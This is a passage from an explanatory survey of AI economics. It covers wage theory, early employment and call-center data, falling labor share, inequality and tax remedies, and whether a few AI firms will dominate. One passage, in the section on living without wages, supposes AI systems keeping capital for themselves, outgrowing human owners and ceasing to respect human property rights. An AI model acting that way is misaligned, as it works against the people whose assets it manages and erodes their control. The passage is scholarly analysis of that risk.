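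Trammell draws the opposite conclusion from history. An economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 could have argued that people would eventually have enough horses, cheese and yurts and spend nearly everything on songs. A thousand years later, people still spend almost nothing on songs, because inventors gave them new things to buy, such as cars and smartphones. In a comment on Imas's essay, Trammell adds that people are hundreds of times richer than in the Dark Ages and still spend close to nothing on human performers. Coca-Cola's original drink likewise fell from over half of American soda sales in 1940 to less than a fifth today, as companies developed hundreds of alternatives. Trammell argues that AI would speed up the invention of new products. Human services also take up customers' time, which becomes more valuable as machine-made entertainment improves.

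Imas replies that the relational sector is much larger than the performing arts. It includes teaching, care and hospitality, and in the United States it already employs nearly 50 million people. But that figure does not show how many people would pay extra for a human once a machine could do the same work. Parents, for example, now hire human teachers because no machine can do the whole job. The art experiment isolates the value of human involvement better, but it measures what people pay for a unique object, and the premium on a print may not carry over to human care in a nursing home.

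Trammell thinks the labor share will probably approach zero in the very long run, but takes no position on whether wages will rise. Imas accepts that it may shrink but expects it to remain substantial. Neither outcome guarantees good pay for most workers. Restrepo suspects that even an art form everyone considered priceless would support rising wages for only a few stars.

### What decides the direction of wages?

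In their survey, Trammell and Korinek find that once production is fully automated, wages depend mainly on how well machines substitute for people and whether natural resources limit output. The table gives their results for an economy in which later progress improves machines but not workers.

| How well machines replace people | Do natural resources limit output? | Wages in the long run |
|---|---|---|
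| Well, but not perfectly | No | Rise ever faster |
| Perfectly | No | Stagnate |
| Well, but not perfectly | Yes | Rise or fall |
| Perfectly | Yes | Fall toward zero |

When resources do limit output and receive a constant share of income, and machines are imperfect substitutes for people, the formula implies that wages rise if the elasticity of substitution between machines and people is less than 1 divided by the resource share. For wages to fall, the elasticity would have to exceed 20 if the resource share were 5%, but only 2 if it were 50%.

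Barnett assumes that machines and workers are perfect substitutes, which means the elasticity of substitution between them is infinite. Once machines can do every job, a preference for human service is one of the few things that could keep the elasticity low. Imas's evidence therefore matters for wages even if Trammell is right that labor's share of income will vanish. Larger economies also allow more specialization, which pushes wages up, while investors who favor robots over equipment for people push wages down. Nobody has measured any of these effects for an economy with AGI, so economists cannot yet tell from the theory whether wages would rise or fall.

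If people can build robots that do all work, however expensive they are, rising wages will eventually make the robots worth buying, even if they never get cheaper. Korinek and Stiglitz argued in 2020 for steering innovation toward technology that helps workers. Trammell and Korinek think that doing so permanently would probably be very inefficient and therefore hard to keep up.

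## What have jobs and pay shown so far?

By late 2026, AI had not noticeably reduced total employment in the United States, but employers were hiring fewer young people for the kinds of office work that AI does well. The best-known evidence comes from ADP, which runs payroll for firms with more than 26 million American workers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) follow a fixed set of those firms, with 3.5 to 5 million employees, from January 2021 to June 2026. They first published the study in August 2025 and revised it a year later.

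They divide occupations into five groups according to how easily a language model could automate their tasks. Software development and customer service are highly exposed, while construction is not. Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment grew by about 6% overall and by 4% in the most exposed group. The difference is much larger among workers aged 22 to 25, whose employment fell by 11% in the two most exposed groups and rose by 10% in the other three. The table shows these changes for every 100 young workers employed in November 2022.

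| | November 2022 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Young workers in more exposed jobs | 57 | 51 |
| Young workers in less exposed jobs | 43 | 47 |
| Total | 100 | 98 |

The more exposed jobs have 51 young workers, 19% fewer than the 63 they would have if they had also grown by 10%. This gap was 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

The 19% gap is not the share of jobs that AI has destroyed, because it can count the same person twice. If a graduate becomes an electrician instead of a programmer, the first row loses a worker and the second gains one. Employers are hiring fewer young workers into exposed jobs rather than dismissing them in large numbers. Young workers leave or lose these jobs less often than in 2022.

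### Is AI the cause?

Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their results descriptive and do not claim to have measured AI's effect. Their best evidence that AI plays a part comes from data on how people use Anthropic's model Claude. Young people's employment fell in occupations where Claude mostly does tasks for its users, but not in those where it mostly helps users do the tasks themselves. The fall was also steepest in the states that use Claude most. Neither interest rates nor remote work would obviously produce this pattern.

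To test other explanations, they compare the most exposed fifth of occupations with the least exposed fifth, after adjusting for other differences between them. To adjust for remote work, for example, they compare occupations in which remote work is about equally common.

| Adjustment | Gap in employment growth, ages 22–25 |
|---|---|
| None | 18 points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 18 points |
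| Remote work | 15 points |
| Share of college graduates | 9 points |
| All three | 8 points |

The last figure is too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Adjusting for education makes the most difference, and education is hard to separate from AI exposure because no occupation in the least exposed group has more than 35% college graduates. If the pandemic left recent graduates less well prepared, the unadjusted comparison would overstate AI's effect. But AI is especially good at using the standardized, written knowledge that colleges teach, so adjusting for education may remove part of AI's real effect. Brynjolfsson and colleagues treat 9 and 18 points as the ends of a range.

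In *Looking for the Ladder*, Google economists Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026) blame interest rates instead. The Federal Reserve began raising rates in March 2022. Advertisements for the most exposed jobs peaked that spring and then fell sharply, months before ChatGPT was released. Almost half the decline among young software engineers and customer service workers had happened by June 2023, before OpenAI sold a version of ChatGPT for companies. Iscenko and Curto Millet find it implausible that employers reorganized their work around an unreliable chatbot so quickly.

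They also explain why a general hiring slowdown could look like an effect specific to young workers. In an occupation with equal numbers of workers at every age from 22 to 65, a year without hiring or dismissals would shrink the group aged 22 to 25 by a quarter, because no new hires would replace those who turn 26. Every older group would stay the same size, because younger colleagues would age into it. Consistent with this, advertisements for junior and senior positions in exposed occupations fell roughly in parallel.

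*Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*, a February reply by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), reports that the jobs most exposed to AI are on average less sensitive to interest rates. Both sides cite the same 2020 study of how rates affect different occupations. Its data predate 2020 and mostly capture effects on industries that produce goods, so the study may understate the effect of the 2022 rate increases on office work.

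Brynjolfsson and colleagues concede that the decline becomes significant only in 2024 once they control for changes in each firm's overall employment, and they think other causes explain at least part of the earlier fall. A 2024 start makes AI a more believable cause, since AI was more capable and more widely used by then. However, the August revision found that the estimates with these controls are sensitive to how the researchers process the data.

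They also argue that the gap has kept growing long after interest rates peaked. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because people spend four years in the 22–25 age group. If hiring dropped in 2022 and stayed low, the group would keep shrinking until about 2026 as smaller cohorts replaced larger ones. Critics would still have to explain why hiring stayed low once rates came down. If the gap is still widening in late 2027, a single shock in 2022 will be a poor explanation.

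### Do other data agree?

Between 2022 and 2024 the gap was 13 points in the ADP data but only 2 points in the American Community Survey, a large annual survey by the Census Bureau. The two sources are close for professional, information and financial services, where both show a gap of more than 20 points. They differ mainly for education, health care and public administration, partly because the Census Bureau changed how it weights the survey. Young people seem to have lost ground in office industries, but the ADP figure is probably too high for the whole country.

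Government employment records support the general pattern. In *You're (not) Hired* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, Tucker compares industries within states. Over the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release, employment of workers aged 22 to 24 fell by 12% in the fifth of industries most exposed to AI and held steady in less exposed industries. Tucker attributes up to a quarter of the relative decline to interest rates. Hiring dropped immediately after the release, which is surprisingly early if employers first had to learn to use AI.

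Studies in Scandinavia find that AI has had little effect on jobs and pay. According to Policy Gradients' *The Bottom Rung*, Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in 11 exposed occupations, matched their answers to government records, and found that AI had no effect on earnings or hours. Researchers writing in ProMarket found little evidence that ChatGPT caused the fall in Swedish job advertisements. Sweden's central bank began raising interest rates seven months before ChatGPT appeared, which helped them separate the effects of the two.

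Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, examined the American class of 2026, which entered a job market where AI was already common. Unemployment among graduates aged 22 to 25 did not rise significantly that summer relative to older graduates or to young people without degrees. The result was the same when they included people who wanted a job but were not looking for one. This is compatible with the payroll data, because a graduate who wanted to be a programmer but works in a café counts as employed.

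### Call centers

Chatbots already answer many customers' questions, so call centers should show an effect early. Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, an October 2026 analysis by a workforce data company, finds that worldwide headcount is 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. Headcount was lower than a year earlier in each of the latest eight quarters, and in no other quarter since 2009. In middle-income countries, call center employment grew at about the same pace as other office work until ChatGPT's release. Since then, it has stalled or shrunk while other office employment has kept growing. Half of the workers who leave call centers go to other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less pay. Only 11% move to better-paid fields such as technical support or software.

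But employment reportedly grew in the Philippines, one of the industry's main centers. In The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026), the economist JC Punongbayan cites figures from the industry's own association showing that contact centers and related business services added about 60,000 workers in 2025, for a total of 1.68 million. The two reports could both be right, because the global decline began in rich countries and the Philippine figure also covers work other than answering customers.

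AI may even send some work to the Philippines. Fortune (2026) quotes the economist Emma Harrington, who suggests that companies can hire across borders more easily when AI reduces language barriers. The association has cut its 2028 employment target for the wider outsourcing industry from 2.5 million to at most 2.14 million, but the lower target still implies growth of about 4% a year, close to the 2025 rate. Punongbayan also points out that employment might have grown faster without AI, and industry totals cannot show whether it would have.

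### Labor's share of income

American workers' share of income was at a record low of 52.8% in the second quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*. The figure covers nonfarm businesses, and the series goes back to 1947 (Nordqvist, 2026, *U.S. businesses produced more per hour*). The Commerce Department, which uses a different measure, put pay and benefits at 49.6% of gross domestic income in the third quarter. Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) notes that 2026 could be the only year since 1929 in which workers receive less than half.

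Most of the decline in labor's share happened before generative AI. EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026) reports a speech by Barr, a Federal Reserve official, who said the share stayed between 60% and 65% after the Second World War and began to fall in 2001. It has lost 7 to 12 points in 25 years, or 0.3 to 0.5 points a year, which is roughly the pace Nordhaus found a decade ago. At that pace, capital's share would take another 65 to 115 years to reach 80%, the level at which growth took off in Nordhaus's simulation. A record low is therefore weak evidence about AI, much weaker than a sharp acceleration in the decline would be.

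### What could test the wage models?

Economists disagree about where employment is heading. In June 2026 the Wall Street Journal surveyed 16 leading economists. According to beSpacific's *We Must Act Now* (2026), eight expected AI to cause no net change in jobs, five expected net losses and three expected net growth. The sample is small, and the question leaves out pay. Total employment could hold steady while millions of people moved to worse jobs. A month later, more than 200 economists, AI researchers and others signed a statement urging governments and companies to deal with AI's economic effects.

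Even perfect data on today's jobs would not be enough to predict what will happen to wages once AI can do nearly all work. In Korinek and Suh's example, wages keep rising until machines can do most tasks, then collapse. Strong wage growth today fits both that model and models in which wages never fall. Trouble for young office workers doesn't establish that wages will fall overall, because earlier technologies also hurt some groups while average pay rose.

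Pay in exposed jobs would be more informative. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (Jackson and Kanik, 2026) models an economy in which AI can replace only some workers. In the model, pay for customer service agents and routine coders follows the price of the AI that competes with them, so it falls even as total output grows. Pay for nurses and managers rises in line with output, and pay for the engineers who build AI rises faster.

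So far, Brynjolfsson and colleagues find little difference in base pay between exposed and other jobs, even among young new hires. This is only weak evidence against Jackson and Kanik's prediction, because employers are often slow to cut pay and the data leave out bonuses and company shares, which matter most in highly paid exposed jobs.

Another sign to watch is the speed of automation, which determines whether wages grow or collapse in Korinek and Suh's simulations. Jones and Tonetti had to rely on ChatGPT to estimate it. A reliable yearly measure would show which path the economy is on. Until one exists, the best substitute is whether the employment gap spreads to experienced workers and to physical jobs such as nursing and construction. If the gap stays confined to junior office work, people will still have plenty of work in the weak links to move to.

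Productivity growth should also speed up if AI is taking over a large part of the economy. Output per hour in American business rose by 2.1% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*, which is far below explosive growth. If pay falls in exposed jobs but productivity growth doesn't speed up, that would suggest ordinary competition from cheap software rather than approaching full automation.

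Call centers may eventually test Imas's prediction that people will pay extra for human service. Once a chatbot can resolve every complaint as well as an agent, companies will keep their agents only if enough customers are willing to pay extra to talk to a person.

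## Who receives the income when labor's share falls?

When labor's share of income falls, the owners of capital and land receive a larger share. That tends to raise inequality, because capital is spread far less equally than the ability to work. Nearly everyone is born with one brain and one pair of hands and can't acquire more or leave them to their children, whereas a rich family can keep adding factories and shares for generations.

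The Gini coefficient measures inequality on a scale from 0, where everyone has the same amount, to 1, where one person has everything. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, a December 2025 essay, Trammell and Patel report that the US coefficient is 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. For shares in public companies, it is probably above 0.9. The richest 1% of households own 54% of those shares, and the poorest half own 1%.

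Suppose the poorest half of a country earns 20% of all wages and 1% of capital income. With a labor share of 60%, that half receives 12.4% of national income. If the labor share drops to 10%, it receives only 2.9%, which leaves it poorer unless output more than quadruples. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, expect the ownership of AI to be even more concentrated than that of other capital. Only a handful of firms can afford to train the best models, and those firms can then copy the models onto as many chips as they can get.

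### Why the gap could keep widening

The economist Thomas Piketty argued in 2013 that because the rich save more and earn higher returns, wealth concentrates over generations unless wars or spendthrift heirs interrupt the process. Trammell and his co-author, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, think Piketty's account is wrong about the past but will probably hold in the future.

In the past, machines were poor substitutes for people, so as the wealthy added more machines, their returns fell and wages rose. Trammell and Patel compare the wealthy to the owners of all the oases in a desert, who dig so many wells that their total income from water falls. Once robots can work without people, this correction to inequality disappears.

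Small differences in returns compound. If one fortune grows by 10% a year and another by 7%, the ratio of the first to the second quadruples in 50 years. At 40% and 30%, which might be possible in an explosive economy, the ratio grows about fortyfold. Trammell and Patel expect such differences because young, fast-growing firms are often private and closed to small investors. Private firms held 8% of American corporate capital in 2000 and hold 19% today. Poorer households keep about half of their wealth in housing, which contributes little to an automated economy. Poor countries would also lose their usual way of catching up, which is to pair underused workers with imported equipment.

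The essay's main remedy is a steeply progressive tax on capital, coordinated worldwide, with special weight on large inheritances. Trammell and Patel admit it would slow growth, because growth would then depend on saving. Capital would also move to countries that didn't tax it. If capital earns 5% a year and all new investment goes to the country with lower taxes, that country needs about a decade to get twice as much capital as its rival. At 100% a year, it needs one year, so a tax haven could soon outgrow the countries trying to punish it.

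Brian Albrecht's *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (Economic Forces, 2026) separates Trammell and Patel's claim that labor's share will go to zero from their claim that a global capital tax is then essentially the only way to contain inequality. They have since qualified the second claim, accepting after a reader's objection that a consumption tax could also equalize what people have to spend. They still think that only redistributing capital itself would stop its ownership from concentrating, which matters if ownership brings political power.

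### Could people live well without wages?

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *Life after work*, expect wages to collapse, perhaps below subsistence, while most people become much richer. They wrote the essay for their company, Mechanize, whose stated goal is to bring about full automation as soon as possible. They argue that people already live on pensions, rents and dividends as well as wages, and that in a much richer world even a small amount of capital would pay for a comfortable retirement.

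Their example is Qatar, where migrants make up about 94% of the workforce and citizens receive most of the welfare benefits. Citizens can retire at 50 with a pension of at least $5,700 a month. If AI systems did the migrants' work, all of humanity could live like this. If American output and tax revenue grew tenfold, the government could lower the retirement age to 18 and pay every adult more than $150,000 a year.

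Barnett and colleagues rely on political redistribution to support people who own nothing. Rich countries have raised social spending from less than 10% of output in the early twentieth century to between 15% and 35% today. They argue that the wealthy would already have blocked redistribution if they could. The rise in spending is good evidence about economies that need workers, but weaker evidence about economies that don't. Barnett and colleagues also limit their reassurance to citizens of rich democracies, which leaves out most of the world.

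Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, describe the worry that governments will stop supporting people whose work has become nearly worthless. They think this is perhaps too fatalistic, since every developed country already supports elderly and disabled people who produce little. But retired people vote, have working relatives and live in states that depend on workers' taxes, and nobody has yet seen how a state behaves when almost everyone's labor has little value.

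Dividends may be no safer than transfers. In *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024), Beren Millidge accepts that people could live as rentiers in an AI economy, but doubts that this would happen by default under competition, even if people owned all the capital at the start. A co-author of a 2025 paper on gradual disempowerment summarizes Millidge's reasons in a comment on Trammell and Patel's essay: rapid change creates new kinds of capital, investors cannot simply buy a share of everything, and AI systems would know better than people what to buy.

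Suppose people own 99% of capital and their holdings grow by 20% a year, while AI systems control the other 1% for themselves and grow it by 30% a year. The human share falls to 50% after 57 years and to 1% after 115. People would still be about 30,000 times richer after 57 years, so a shrinking share need not make them poor. It would hurt them if they had to compete with AI systems for land or energy, or if AI systems stopped respecting property rights that people could no longer enforce.

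Trammell and Patel assume instead that the best AI advisers will invest on behalf of human owners, so the AI systems' better information would make their clients richer. The disagreement is therefore largely about whether AI systems will act for the people whose money they manage.

According to one passage in the LessWrong discussion of *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, some aristocrats adapted to the rise of industry by becoming industrialists and profited greatly. But an aristocrat could learn to run a factory as well as anyone else, whereas people may have no way to keep up with AI.

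### Who would buy the goods?

Owners might support redistribution out of self-interest, because they need customers. Saint-Paul (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, the Collapse of Consumer Society, and Oligarchy*, models consumers who buy goods in a fixed order, from necessities to luxuries, until their money runs out. Mass production makes each unit cheaper but requires skilled staff, so it is profitable only if enough people buy the product. The owners of the mass-production methods, whom Saint-Paul calls oligarchs, replace their skilled staff with AI. Each saves on salaries, but together they eliminate the middle class that bought the luxuries, so mass production survives only for necessities.

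For example, suppose every worker earns 10, each good sells for 1, and mass production costs 0.5 per unit. Without redistribution, workers buy the first ten goods, and the maker of the thirteenth sells nothing. A 46% tax on profits would fund a basic income of 3 per worker, enough to buy 13 goods when added to their wages. The maker of the thirteenth would then earn 0.27 per customer after tax. The bread maker, who would have sold to everyone anyway, would earn 0.27 per customer instead of 0.5.

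If the luxury maker sets policy, workers get the basic income. If the government cannot collect enough tax to fund it, the luxury maker may prefer to block AI and keep the middle class in its jobs. But if the oligarchs compete to buy influence, the makers of necessities outbid the others, and AI is adopted without redistribution. Those makers would oppose AI only if they expected it to bring high taxes.

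Saint-Paul assumes that oligarchs hold political power, so the model cannot show that AI would create an oligarchy. It does show that an oligarchy's need for customers might not protect anyone else. The collapse of mass consumption also depends on AI firms having enough market power to keep prices high after costs fall. If competition pushed the price of each good down to 0.5, workers could afford 20 goods without any tax.

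### What tax would replace wages?

Suppose workers used to receive 60 of every 100 units of output, and labor's share then falls to 20% while output stays the same. Workers now get 20 and owners get 80. To give workers back the missing 40, the government has to take half of the owners' income. In general,

tax rate = (0.6 − sY) / ((1 − s)Y)

where s is the new labor share and Y is output relative to its old level. The table shows the rates for other cases, with zero where wages alone are at least as high as before.

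| New labor share | Output unchanged | Output doubles | Output rises tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 33% | 0% | 0% |
| 20% | 50% | 13% | 0% |
| 5% | 58% | 26% | 1% |
| 0% | 60% | 30% | 6% |

These rates keep workers' total income at its old level. To give workers 60% of a larger output, the government would need the rates in the "output unchanged" column no matter how much the economy grew. Growth therefore lowers the tax rate needed to prevent poverty, but not the rate needed to prevent inequality. The calculation leaves out existing taxes on capital and assumes that owners don't invest less or move their money abroad.

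Governments would also need a new way to pay for everything else. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public finance in the age of AI*, calculate the most that a tax on labor can raise, as a share of output:

s / (1 + εs)

Here ε measures how much less people work when the tax reduces their take-home pay. If ε is 0.5, labor taxes can raise at most 46% of output at a labor share of 60%, but less than 10% at a labor share of 10%. American taxes of all kinds come to about 25% of output. Once the labor share fell below 29%, labor taxes could not raise that much at any tax rate. *Life after work* arrives at its $150,000 payments by assuming that tax revenue grows with output, which would require a different tax system.

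As long as people consume most of what the economy produces, Korinek and Lockwood would rely mainly on taxing consumption. A consumption tax at a constant rate falls on people who live on wealth as well as wage earners, and it doesn't penalize saving. Raising all of today's US revenue this way would take a tax of about 37.5% on top of prices. In their basic model, replacing a tax on the ordinary return to capital with a higher consumption tax can leave everyone at least as well off. They favor taxing rents heavily, but would tax capital's ordinary return only if evasion or other practical problems kept consumption taxes too low.

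Consumption taxes would raise little from AI systems, or from a few extremely rich owners, if they reinvested nearly everything. Korinek and Lockwood compare taxing them to harvesting a growing tree, since taking more now leaves less to grow. In their simplest model, the best yearly tax on AI capital equals the rate at which people discount the future, about 4%. With that tax, capital that would otherwise grow by 20% a year grows by about 15%, and so does the income people receive from it. With other plausible preferences, the best tax is about 11%. Both figures assume that the government can still collect the tax from the owners, whether human or artificial.

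### How do the remedies compare?

| Remedy | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Consumption tax | Taxes spending, whatever the source of the money | Misses reinvested income and leaves ownership concentrated |
| Progressive capital tax | Takes a larger share of larger fortunes | Slows investment and drives it abroad |
| Token tax | Adds a surcharge to the use of AI models | Misses the income of hardware owners |
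| Public wealth fund | The state owns shares and pays out the dividends | Citizens depend on the state to keep paying |
| Universal basic capital | Each citizen owns shares directly | Fails if people sell their shares or cannot defend their ownership |
| Windfall Clause | AI companies promise in advance to share exceptional profits | Binds only the companies that sign |

Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*, propose a percentage surcharge on tokens, the pieces of text that language models read and write and that AI companies already charge for. Cloud companies would check the token counts, since they run the models. The money would go to the country where people use the AI, which would help countries that have no AI companies.

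Irwin and colleagues would exempt business use from the token tax to avoid discouraging investment. An accounting firm that replaced 100 employees with AI would pay no token tax, even though this kind of change erodes wages. Growiec and colleagues rank the token tax as the least effective policy they survey. It could reduce inequality for a while, but they expect AI software to become so plentiful that most income goes to the owners of chips and robots.

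They judge universal basic capital more promising because it is the only policy they consider that changes who owns capital, and because its payments grow automatically with the capital stock. The shares must not be transferable, or ownership would concentrate again. Korinek and Lockwood add that public or widely held stakes work like insurance, since they pay little if AI disappoints and a lot if it transforms the economy.

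Trammell and Ho rank such schemes by how much control they give citizens. A basic income gives the least, a public fund more, and individual shares more still. The scheme that gives the most would provide each citizen with a switch that could shut down some valuable equipment, as a substitute for the power to strike. They offer this mainly to illustrate the principle, and warn that it would carry immense risks if done badly.

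Under a Windfall Clause, a company promises to give away part of any profit above a very high threshold, which requires no new law. Companies might agree to this before they know which of them will succeed, because the promise would cost nothing in an ordinary year. If a company promised half of any yearly profit above $1 trillion, a profit of $1.5 trillion would yield $250 billion, or about $30 for each person in the world. But the company could spend its money on expansion instead of reporting a profit, and a firm that size might be hard to force to keep its promise. The clause would also raise nothing if competition kept profits down and the gains went to customers.

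## Will a few AI companies capture the gains?

AI companies will have large profits to share only if competition does not erode them. Industrial organization, the study of how markets are structured, gives several reasons to expect one or a few firms to come to dominate frontier AI, the most capable models at any given time. By late 2026 that had not happened. Several companies sold frontier models, and both OpenAI and Anthropic had operating losses.

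### Why frontier AI might tend toward monopoly

One reason a few companies might capture the gains is that a model is expensive to develop but cheap to run for one more customer, as Korinek and Vipra (2024) point out in *Concentrating Intelligence*. The computing power to train Google's Gemini Ultra in 2023 cost an estimated $130 million, and spending on frontier training was roughly tripling every year. In 2024, OpenAI charged about $1 for 100,000 tokens of GPT-4o output, which was probably close to the cost of producing them. One model can also edit prose, check code and plan holidays, so a single training run serves many markets.

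A textbook model of competition shows how a fixed cost limits the number of firms. Suppose customers spend $100 billion a year on AI whatever the price, and n identical firms each decide how much to supply. Each firm takes in 100/n billion dollars. It keeps a fraction 1/n of that after paying its running costs, because prices are higher when there are fewer rivals. That leaves each firm with

100 / n² billion dollars

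to pay for research and training. A firm that cannot cover its fixed cost with this money has to leave the market.

| Yearly fixed cost per firm | Firms that can survive | Price relative to running cost |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 10 | 1.11 times |
| $4 billion | 5 | 1.25 times |
| $10 billion | 3 | 1.5 times |
| $25 billion | 2 | 2 times |

A bigger market makes room for more firms, so the number that survive depends on whether sales grow as fast as fixed costs. If fixed costs tripled every year while the market doubled, the number of firms would fall from ten to five in less than four years. Korinek and Vipra think it is unclear whether sales or fixed costs will grow faster.

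Competition can also be fiercer than in this model. If customers see all AI models as interchangeable and buy the cheapest, the price falls to the running cost and no firm recovers its fixed cost. Korinek and Vipra thought the 2024 market came close to this. In head-to-head comparisons, users preferred the top-ranked model to the second only about 52% of the time. A monopoly could still emerge later. Many digital platforms lost money for years until most gave up and the survivors raised their profits.

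A leader could also stay ahead because having more users gives it more data for improving its model, though Korinek and Vipra do not consider this the main source of better quality. They cite a result by the economist Joshua Gans that followers can catch up if additional data loses its usefulness quickly enough. *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026) presents a more pessimistic model, in which the market becomes a natural monopoly once learning from users is strong enough relative to how quickly data goes out of date.

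Chips and skilled researchers are scarce, and researchers prefer to work where the chips are. New companies therefore have to pay extra to hire people away from the leaders. Customers also tend to stay with the service they know. The most extreme possibility is a feedback loop in AI research, in which the company with the best internal model uses it to build the next one faster and so pulls further ahead. Korinek and Vipra note that if that process led to AGI, the market for AI models would be the entire economy.

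### Racing for the prize

A company that expects the winner to dominate has a reason to take fewer precautions so that it can finish first. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this as a race between teams to build the first powerful AI. Chance determines each team's capability, and each team chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. If the winner's safety is 0.7, its AI has a 70% chance of working and a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

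A disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A working AI is worth 1 to the team that built it and 1 − e to every other team. Armstrong and colleagues call e "enmity". For companies, it could equally stand for the size of the prize, since it measures how much more a team gains from winning than from a rival's win.

If the teams know one another's capabilities, the leader chooses

safety = lead / e

up to a maximum of 1. Suppose the leader is 0.2 ahead and e is 0.5, so the leader's safety is 0.4. The runner-up could win by cutting its own safety to just under 0.2, which would give it almost a 20% chance of an AI worth 1. If it lets the leader win, it has a 40% chance of an outcome worth 0.5. Both options are worth about 0.2, so the runner-up has no reason to take the extra risk. If the leader were any more careful, the runner-up would try to overtake it.

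Doubling e to 1 cuts the leader's safety to 0.2 and raises the chance of disaster from 60% to 80%. Halving the lead instead has the same effect. The table gives the chance of disaster when capabilities vary between 0 and 2, a range wide enough for differences in capability to matter more than differences in safety.

| What each team knows | Two teams, e = 1 | Five teams, e = 1 | Five teams, e = 0.5 |
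|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 20% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% | 44% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% | 45% |

More teams usually mean more danger, because the runner-up is likely to be closer to the leader. Armstrong and colleagues were more surprised that information can be harmful. In this example, two teams take every precaution when they know nothing about their positions in the race, but they start to cut corners once they can see how close it is. Today's public rankings of AI models provide this kind of information.

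The percentages come from an invented scale and are not forecasts. The model also assumes that precautions always slow a team down. In ordinary markets, customers will pay for a safer product, but mainly when it protects them. They have less reason to pay for strangers' safety, so competition can still erode precautions against a disaster that would hit everyone. The assumption that there is only one winner is more doubtful for AI companies. If the runner-up can also build a profitable business, e is small and the pressure to cut corners is weaker.

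Policies against monopoly can make the race between AI developers closer. To stop a leader from pulling away, Korinek and Vipra suggest that companies share research results and give outsiders quick access to their best tools. They also favor open models, which anyone can download and run. They accept that competition can conflict with safety, and conclude that safety will have to come first if AI becomes seriously dangerous. Armstrong and colleagues similarly favor mergers between teams, but their model leaves out what a single merged developer might do with its power.

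### Has the monopoly appeared?

When Korinek and Vipra circulated the first version of their paper, *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023), OpenAI's GPT-4 had a clear technical lead. A year later, 14 companies had models better than the original GPT-4. One of them, Elon Musk's xAI, had the third-ranked model in the world 17 months after its founding.

OpenAI's commercial lead lasted longer. At the end of 2023, OpenAI and Microsoft, which sold products built on OpenAI's models, received 69% of all spending on generative AI. But Anthropic overtook OpenAI in quarterly revenue in the second quarter of 2026, despite OpenAI's head start in user data and customer habit. In the third quarter, Anthropic took in $17 billion and OpenAI $10 billion, according to *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026). The real gap is probably smaller,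 because Anthropic includes sales through its cloud partners while OpenAI counts only its share of some such sales.

Open models, also called open-weight models, put further pressure on the leaders. Epoch AI finds that since January 2026 the best of them have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months. The lag depends on the test. A later analysis listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at six to seven months for cyber capabilities, and Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports a similar estimate of four to seven months by a British government institute. Across 17 benchmarks, *How far behind are open models?* finds a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. The private tests are probably a better guide, since developers can tune their models to tests they have seen.

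The lag works like a very short patent for the leader. Suppose a company spends $1 billion on a model and can charge more than its running costs only until an open model catches up. To break even, it has to earn $250 million a month above running costs if the lag is four months, or $100 million a month if it is ten.

Followers can shorten the lag through distillation, training a model on a stronger model's answers, which gives them part of what the leader discovered without funding the research themselves. But distillation requires access to the stronger model, so it would not help them catch up with a company that kept its best model to itself. Comparisons of released models would also miss that company's lead. This matters because the feedback loop in research depends on the models companies use internally.

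AI prices have fallen quickly. In the 18 months after GPT-4's release, OpenAI cut the cost of generating a given amount of text by 92%. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that rivaled OpenAI's o1 at one thirtieth of the cost. Dina reports that OpenAI's recovery in late 2026 was partly due to further aggressive price cuts.

The first three years therefore went against the monopoly prediction, but many platform monopolies also began with a period of competition and heavy losses. In 2024 Microsoft, Amazon and Google struck deals resembling takeovers with the smaller developers Inflection, Adept and Character.ai, and Korinek and Vipra attribute these deals partly to the rising cost of staying at the frontier. The prediction will look much stronger if more frontier developers drop out, prices rise, and open models fall further behind.

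### Developers, chip makers or users?

Nvidia, which designs most of the chips that AI companies use, earns far more than the developers.

| Third quarter of 2026 | Revenue | Profit or loss |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $10.0 billion | −$10.9 billion (adjusted operating loss) |
| Anthropic | $17.0 billion | −$0.6 billion (operating loss) |
| Nvidia (quarter to October 25) | $115.8 billion | $65.3 billion (net income) |

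The companies measure profit differently, but that doesn't explain so large a gap. Nvidia's profit was more than twice the two developers' combined revenue. Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026) reports a gross margin of 74.8%, which means the products cost about a quarter of what customers paid for them. Much of this income is economic rent, since good AI chips are scarce and few companies can design them. In early 2024, Nvidia had an estimated 98% of the market for graphics chips in data centers.

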